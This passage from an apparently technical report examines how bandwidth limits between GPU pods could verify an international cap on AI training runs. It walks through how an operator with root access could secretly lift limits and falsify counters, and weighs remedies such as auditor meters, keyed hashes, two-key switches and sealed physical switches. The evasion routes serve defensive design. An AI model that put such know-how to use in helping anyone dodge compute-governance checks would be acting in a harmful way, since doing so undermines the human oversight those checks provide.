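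Model loading is harder to separate from cheating. Loading Llama 3.1 405B brings 810 GB into a pod, the same size as its gradients at two bytes each, so an auditor can't tell the two apart from the incoming counter alone. The outgoing counter can show the difference, but TCP acknowledgments for a model loaded at full speed would come to about 16 GB, more than the 11 GB of a compressed update. An auditor who allowed for the acknowledgments would leave room to send an update. Larger packets could reduce the acknowledgments to about 3 GB. Comparing packet counts with byte counts would also help, because acknowledgments are much smaller than ordinary data packets.

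Letting the operator lift the limit on only one pod at a time would make false maintenance less useful, because the other pod's limit would still slow any direct exchange between two pods. A cheater could work around this by saving an update to shared storage during one pod's maintenance and reading it during another's. That would be slower and would leave large, unexplained totals on the counters of both pods and the storage system.

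## Root access: how the limits are undone and what would prevent it

The notices, counters and logs that an auditor reads come from devices that the operator's own staff administer. Those staff have root access, meaning full control of a machine, including its settings, software and logs. They can therefore remove a limit and alter the evidence of whether it is still in place.

### Who can change each setting

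Different administrators control different kinds of limit. The times in this table are rough estimates of how long one change takes someone who already has the right password.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Server operating system | Server administrator | Seconds |
| NIC | Usually the server administrator | Seconds, or minutes if the card needs a restart |
| DPU | DPU administrator, who may be someone else | Seconds |
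| Switch (port speed, VLAN, access list, rate limiter) | Network administrator | Seconds |
| InfiniBand partition | Whoever runs the subnet manager | About a minute |
| Scale-up partition | Administrator of the scale-up switches | Minutes, including a GPU reset |
| Many devices at once | Whoever runs the central control software | Minutes |

In a large company these may be different people, and the server team may have no password for the switches. This separation protects the company from a careless or disloyal employee, but it doesn't protect an auditor from the company, because they all work for the same management, which can order a change or give one person every password. The devices are also in the operator's building, and manufacturers generally provide a way to regain control of a device when nobody knows its password, so an administrator who refused to cooperate could only cause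 a delay.

Sometimes root access to one machine is enough to undo the limits. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), a deployment guide for DPUs, describes a demonstration network with two worker servers. A single physical machine hosts the firewall, the computer from which administrators log in, the system that installs other machines, and the three virtual servers that run the control software. A production cluster would spread these over several machines for reliability, but the same team would probably run them all.

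Operators have good reasons to concentrate control in this way. Parts fail often in a large cluster, so somebody must be able to isolate a faulty switch or move work to other servers at any hour. A company that had to ask an outsider before every repair would lose a lot of expensive computing time.

### Why reversal takes minutes

A configuration limit leaves the fast hardware in place. A 400 Gb/s port that runs at 10 Gb/s still has its lanes, transceiver and cable, and it returns to full speed once both ends are set back to 400 Gb/s. Removing a rate limiter or an access rule doesn't even interrupt the link.

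The size of a cluster offers little protection, because operators use software to configure thousands of switches. Working by hand at two minutes per switch, one administrator would need about 217 hours to change the 6,500 switches that a network for 83,000 GPUs might have. Control software that handles 500 switches at a time would finish in 26 minutes. The number of switches to change could be much smaller, because many pod boundaries involve only some of them.

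A single configuration change can accidentally disable a large network. On July 8, 2022, staff at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, were upgrading its network. According to *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (Xona Partners, 2024), a report for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the staff removed an access list from some routers' configurations. Without that filter, a flood of routing information overwhelmed the routers at the core of the network. Rogers told the regulator that its staff made the change at 4:43 a.m. and that the core began to fail at 4:45. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted 26 hours.

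Rogers had a process for judging the risk of such changes. The company originally rated the whole seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but its algorithm lowered the rating to low because the earlier phases went well. Staff removed the filter in the sixth phase, after the rating had dropped.

Meta, then called Facebook, had a similar accident on October 4, 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command meant to assess the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that joins the company's data centers. The command cut every backbone connection and took the data centers offline worldwide. Janardhan (2021), Meta's head of infrastructure, explains in *More details about the October 4 outage* that the company had a tool for stopping dangerous commands, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours.

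Neither network was an AI cluster, and breaking a network is much easier than getting a large training run to work on one. An operator who lifted the limits on hundreds of pods would also need working routes between them and training software set up for the larger network. The operator would probably want to test this setup first, and the tests would add to the byte counters. Still, the accidents are good evidence that one change can affect a whole company's network within minutes. It happened despite a review process at one company and an automatic check at the other, and an operator who wanted the change could approve it and turn the check off.

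Repairs took far longer than the changes that made them necessary. Meta's engineers lost both their normal and out-of-band access, so the company had to send people to the data centers, where security designed to keep intruders out slowed them down. Any operator that remembers such an outage will resist losing its emergency access, so a remedy that locks out the operator's administrators has to offer another way to make urgent repairs.

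### Changing a limit and hiding the change

An operator who wants to cheat has to raise the limit and hide the change from the auditor. Root access helps with both, but some remedies prevent only one.

In the prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the auditor supplies the monitoring software, but all of it runs on the operator's machines, so the operator could change the numbers at any step between the counter and the alarm. The researchers call this version "trivially spoofable" and think an average developer, let alone a state, could hide a violation without much effort. They accepted the weakness because they wanted something companies could easily adopt to build confidence within one country, and they don't consider it ready for production.

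A device under the operator's full control can report a limit that it isn't applying. Attestation makes this harder, but current attestation mostly covers the software a device started with, not the settings an administrator changes later.

If there is money for only one safeguard, an independent meter on the uplink looks like a better purchase than a lock that keeps the operator from raising the limits. As long as the operator can't tamper with the meter, every large exchange leaves a record even if the limits are raised, and an auditor who reads the meter once a day would discover a long training run near its start. With only the lock, the auditor has no independent measurements, so a flaw in it could go unnoticed for months.

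Metering the uplink can also be fairly simple. A passive optical splitter is a piece of glass that sends part of the light in a fiber down a second fiber. With a splitter on the uplink, the auditor's meter can count the traffic without being in its path, so a broken meter wouldn't interrupt the service. The operator may object that the meter receives the data itself and not just its volume. Encrypting the traffic inside the pod would answer most of that objection.

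The meter's results still have to reach the auditor unaltered. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, an engineering report on devices that record network traffic, suggests keyed hashes for a similar purpose. A keyed hash is a short fingerprint that depends on both the data and a secret key. If only the auditor's device holds the key, the operator can't produce a valid fingerprint for a false record. A meter could protect its running total of bytes the same way.

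A meter detects violations but doesn't prevent them. Detection is enough if a violation takes weeks and somebody will act on the report, but not if it takes only a single transfer. Neither a meter nor a locked limiter helps if an undeclared cable bypasses the uplink, so inspectors still have to look for such cables.

### Leaving an agreement openly

Scher and Thiergart see reversibility as both a benefit and a weakness of limits in networking equipment. Their design relies on physical equipment, so both points apply even more strongly to a limit that is only a setting.

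The main benefit of reversible limits is that the parties can correct mistakes and adapt. The right pod size for training is very different from the right size for inference, and the right bandwidth will change as hardware and training methods improve. If researchers found a safe way to conduct large training runs, governments could lift the limits without replacing their accelerators. Being able to leave the treaty easily could also make a state more willing to sign, since it wouldn't be permanently damaging its data centers for an agreement that might fail.

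But a government can change its mind just as easily. Scher and Thiergart give the example of the JCPOA, the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program, which the United States left in 2018 after a change of president. They conclude that limits meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent than networking equipment. They also doubt that limits built into chips would last that long, because a state that openly rejected the rules could manufacture its own unregulated chips.

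No network setting can stop a government that openly withdraws from the agreement. It doesn't need to deceive anyone, so it can unlock, unplug or replace any equipment that enforces the limit. The design of the limit can affect how long this takes, and so how much time other governments have to respond.

Training itself often takes up most of that time. A run like Llama 3.1 405B's takes about 70 days on 128 pods of 128 H100s. The run can start almost at once if the limits are settings, whereas spending ten days restoring cables first would delay the finish to day 80, which hardly changes the position of other governments.

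The delay matters more on a larger and newer cluster. Meta's 83,000 GB200 GPUs would fill about 1,150 racks of 72, and at 40% of their theoretical speed they could repeat the Llama run in about six days. Ten days of work on the cables would then more than double the warning time. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the same cluster more than five months, so ten days would again add little. The delay is therefore most useful when the agreement forbids training runs that the cluster could finish quickly.

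Secret violation is different because the operator needs the agreement to appear intact, and here the ease of changing a setting is a real problem. Control software can lift the limits across a whole network in minutes and restore them just as quickly, with very few people involved. If the operator has to move hundreds of cables, technicians and guards will see the work, and any of them might talk. The training team would know about the run in both cases, but with a configuration limit nobody else would have to know.

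### DPUs closed to the server's administrator

Cloud companies already have to enforce network rules against people with root access. When they rent out a whole server, the customer controls its operating system and could remove any limit set there. The companies can put the rules on a DPU instead.

In the arrangement NVIDIA calls zero trust, the server's operating system sees the DPU as an ordinary network card and can't access the software that manages it. Administrators reach the DPU through a small management processor on the card, over a separate out-of-band network. Even a customer who has taken over the whole server can't change the rules on the DPU.

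This depends on who administers the DPU. NVIDIA's guide requires whoever deploys the system to set the same root password on the management processor of every DPU that the control software will manage. In a cloud, the cloud company does this, and the customer never learns the password. An AI company subject to a bandwidth limit is in the cloud company's position. It could lock its own server team out of the DPUs and still let its network team raise every limit.

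The design would restrain the operator only if the auditor held the password, but the operator would then have to trust the auditor not to misuse the DPU. NVIDIA's guide also includes steps for installing Argus, a security service that uses the DPU to read parts of the server's memory. Argus reports new processes, network connections and hashes of running programs, and needs no cooperation from the server. An auditor with root access to the DPU might be able to install something similar. The operator would then expose far more than traffic volumes, and network limits were attractive because they exposed only those.

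Both parties could agree on a fixed set of DPU software and inspect it together, but the operator would still have the card and could replace it or add an ordinary NIC beside it. The auditor would therefore have to seal the servers or check their hardware regularly.

The operator may also have to buy many cards. The cluster used earlier as an audit example, with four pods and 72 servers, has 288 GPU ports at 400 Gb/s. If ordinary NICs serve those ports now, the operator might have to replace all 288. Alternatively, the operator could turn off the GPU ports and give each server one DPU as its only way out, which works if the scale-up network already connects the whole pod.

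Amodo's 2026 prototype works this way. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as limiting bandwidth at the level of the tray, the removable unit that holds one server in a rack, and they see its success as evidence that network limits are viable. The prototype supports the technical claim that a DPU can hold a server to a limit, but whether the limit binds the operator still depends on the password.

Limiting each tray works well in a rack where NVLink carries the traffic between trays. It works less well for a pod of 16 H100 servers, which exchange intermediate results over the scale-out network. The DPU would have to let traffic within the pod through at full speed and slow down everything else, so the list of servers in the pod would be one more setting to protect.

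### Changes that need two keys

The operator and the auditor could share control of the device, rather than the auditor having full control. The device would accept a new configuration only if both had signed it with their secret keys. This would prevent the operator from raising a limit alone, and the auditor from installing software or cutting off the service alone.

The device itself has to check the signatures. Many companies already require a second person to approve changes in their control software, but an administrator who can log in to a switch directly can bypass it. A real two-key system would need switches that reject all unsigned changes to the protected settings and cannot boot software that lacks this check. Both parties would then depend on the manufacturer, because whoever can sign new switch software could remove the check. If the manufacturer is based in one party's country,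 the other may find that hard to accept.

The operator could also reuse an old permission. Suppose both parties sign a configuration that lifts the limit for maintenance in March. If the switch accepted the same file again in June, the operator could lift the limit without asking the other party. Each signed file therefore needs a number that the switch will accept only once, and an expiry time that the switch checks against a clock the operator can't set back.

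Emergencies would be the main practical difficulty. In the earlier example of a 6,500-switch network, perhaps four or five changes a day would affect a pod boundary, and some would be urgent, so the auditor would need staff on call around the clock. An operator whose uplink failed at night would lose money until the auditor added the second signature, and might suspect the auditor of delaying on purpose.

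The parties could avoid much of this by requiring both keys only for changes that loosen a limit. The operator could then lower a limit, close a port or remove a route between pods with its own key, which would let it isolate a faulty device immediately. The auditor could also sign a few replacement configurations in advance, so that a spare switch could take over with the same limits as the broken one. These rules make the software more complicated, and somebody has to define precisely which changes count as loosening, because the order of two lines in an access list can determine whether a change loosens a limit.

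Shared control would take longer to develop than the other software remedies because switch makers would have to build it. An operator might achieve a weaker version without new hardware by giving the auditor sole access to one boundary switch, which would in effect serve as the auditor's limiter. The operator would keep control of all the other switches.

### A limiter that the auditor controls

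The auditor can own an inline limiter on the uplink, set its rate and seal its case. The operator can change anything else in the cluster without affecting the limit, so the auditor doesn't need to trust those other settings. The auditor must still check that traffic has no other way out of the cluster.

The limiter has to be placed where each pod's traffic leaves the pod. Cankaya notes that much of the traffic on storage and compute networks stays at the lower levels of switches, so it never reaches a device at a higher level. If two pods share a leaf switch and the limiter is above that switch, the pods can exchange gradients that never pass through the limiter.

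Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about network taps. They consider it very difficult to tap the links of individual chips, such as NVLink or the connections to memory. Taps at the server or a higher level are more practical, although they capture less. The auditor would have to make sure that the taps show signs of any tampering and verify that no significant amount of data leaves through side channels.

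Placing one device per pod also keeps the cost reasonable. Amodo Design estimates that hashing all the traffic on a 400 Gb/s link would take roughly one 2U server. (A unit, or U, is 4.4 cm of rack height, and a common rack holds 42.) For the 83,000 scale-out ports in Meta's cluster, the hashing equipment would fill almost 4,000 racks, over three times the number of GPU racks. If each of the 1,150 GPU racks had one uplink, it would fill about 55.

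A limiter whose own ports run at 10 Mb/s could use a small, simple processor, because it never receives more than about 15,000 packets a second. A 400 Gb/s link can deliver up to 595 million of the smallest Ethernet packets a second. Amodo Design found that a BlueField-3 DPU could hash traffic from such a link at only about 162 Gb/s with its fastest method, while a server with a 32-core processor could keep up with the full rate for packets of 1,500 bytes or more. Even if someone corrupted the limiter's software and removed the 1 Mb/s limit, its ports would still hold the traffic to 10 Mb/s.

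The operator has its own reasons to distrust a sealed box from the auditor. The box might copy traffic or contain a hidden way into the network. Encryption protects the content of the traffic, but the box could still stop it, so a company would be giving a regulator the means to shut down its service. The risk is greater between states, because one government might be able to switch off AI services in the other's hospitals and banks during a crisis.

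If the box fails, blocking the uplink is safer for the agreement than letting all traffic through, which would give the operator a reason to make the box fail. Blocking would leave users without the service until a replacement arrived, so the operator would want a sealed spare on site and a design that accepts no commands from outside the building. With that design, an auditor would have to send someone to change the rate.

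It would be simpler if both parties could trust the same device, but Cankaya reports in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that arms control researchers spent three decades trying and failing to build such electronics for nuclear treaties. It is extremely hard to prove that a chip contains no hidden functions. Researchers have made working hardware trojans by changing only the chemical treatment of parts of a chip during manufacture. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout the same, so even an electron microscope is very unlikely to reveal it.

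The operator and the auditor don't need to share a device if each puts its own limiter in series, as Lucid Computing suggests for its traffic shapers. A hidden function in the operator's limiter can't then raise the limit set in the auditor's. This arrangement takes twice the equipment, and a fault in either device can interrupt the service.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the same principle in a more ambitious design that checks what the accelerators computed as well as how much they communicated. The only components both parties have to trust are analog ones simple enough to inspect. For the digital parts, the design relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring. Two slow limiters in series are a much easier case, because each only has to count packets.

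If the auditor's limiter has 10 Mb/s ports, loading a large model through it would take days, even with the 1 Mb/s cap removed. Either the limiter has to be fast enough for model loading, which makes it complex again, or the pod needs a second path that is normally closed.

### A physical switch watched by cameras

Scher and Thiergart's two-position switch would provide that second path, and an inspector or a camera can check its position without a password.

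The lever that the camera watches must physically control the data path. If it only sends a message to a processor that applies the limit in software, it is just another way to enter a setting, and an administrator could override the limit without moving the lever. If the lever physically breaks the fast connection, as unplugging a cable does, an administrator cannot restore it through software.

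The auditor then has to trust the cameras and the equipment. An operator's staff might block a camera's view or replace its footage, so the auditor would want its own sealed cameras and some unannounced inspections. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the networking equipment's supply chain, because someone could secretly build a cable or switch to carry more data than it is labeled for.

Scher and Thiergart also worry about hidden radio links. A 500 Mb/s connection, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Every opening for cables, air or cooling water would need attention, and maintenance would be slower. They don't give a price for this, but they rate the feasibility of the whole approach as high and expect these security problems to be solvable.

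A two-position switch makes a violation visible but doesn't make it slow. In a cluster with 1,150 pods, 20 people who each needed a minute per switch could move all of them to the fast position in under an hour. That would hardly hinder a government that is openly leaving an agreement. But the switch makes secret cheating much harder than a configuration limit does. Low-communication training might need the fast position about once an hour in every participating pod, so staff would have to keep walking through the building in front of the auditor's cameras, or install motors that the cameras would also see.

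### When a limit stops being a setting

If an administrator with all of the operator's passwords can raise a limit alone, it is only a configuration limit, however many approvals the company's own rules call for. It is more than a setting if raising it requires either another party's consent or a physical change that the auditor can see.

| Arrangement | What the auditor has to trust | What the operator gives up | What it takes to raise the limit |
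|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | The operator | Nothing | An administrator |
| DPU with the operator's password | The operator | Nothing | The DPU's administrator |
| DPU with the auditor's password | The DPU's maker; seals on the servers | Privacy, possibly including the servers' memory | The auditor, or different hardware |
| Two keys | The switch's maker | Fast emergency changes | Both parties |
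| Auditor's inline limiter | Its own device; no other path out | Control over whether the service stays up | The auditor, or a new cable |
| Two limiters in series | Its own device; no other path out | The same, plus money and space | Both parties, or a new cable |
| Two-position switch | Cameras, inspections and the equipment's supply chain | Access to the building | A visible movement |

By this test, the same product can pass in one setup and fail in another. A limit enforced by a DPU is still only a setting if the operator has merely locked out its own server team, but not if only the auditor holds the DPU's password. Similarly, a port configured to run at 10 Gb/s is easy to speed up from a desk. If the port's transceiver can't run any faster, someone has to replace it in person, and a seal on the module would show that they had.

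Physical limits don't always require new equipment. An operator could unplug the cables between pods, let the auditor seal the empty ports, and leave one slow uplink per pod. This takes labor and makes the cluster less flexible, but it requires no shared passwords and no agreement about whose electronics to trust. Even an administrator who exploited every software weakness described here in the remaining switches would have no fast cable between pods to use.
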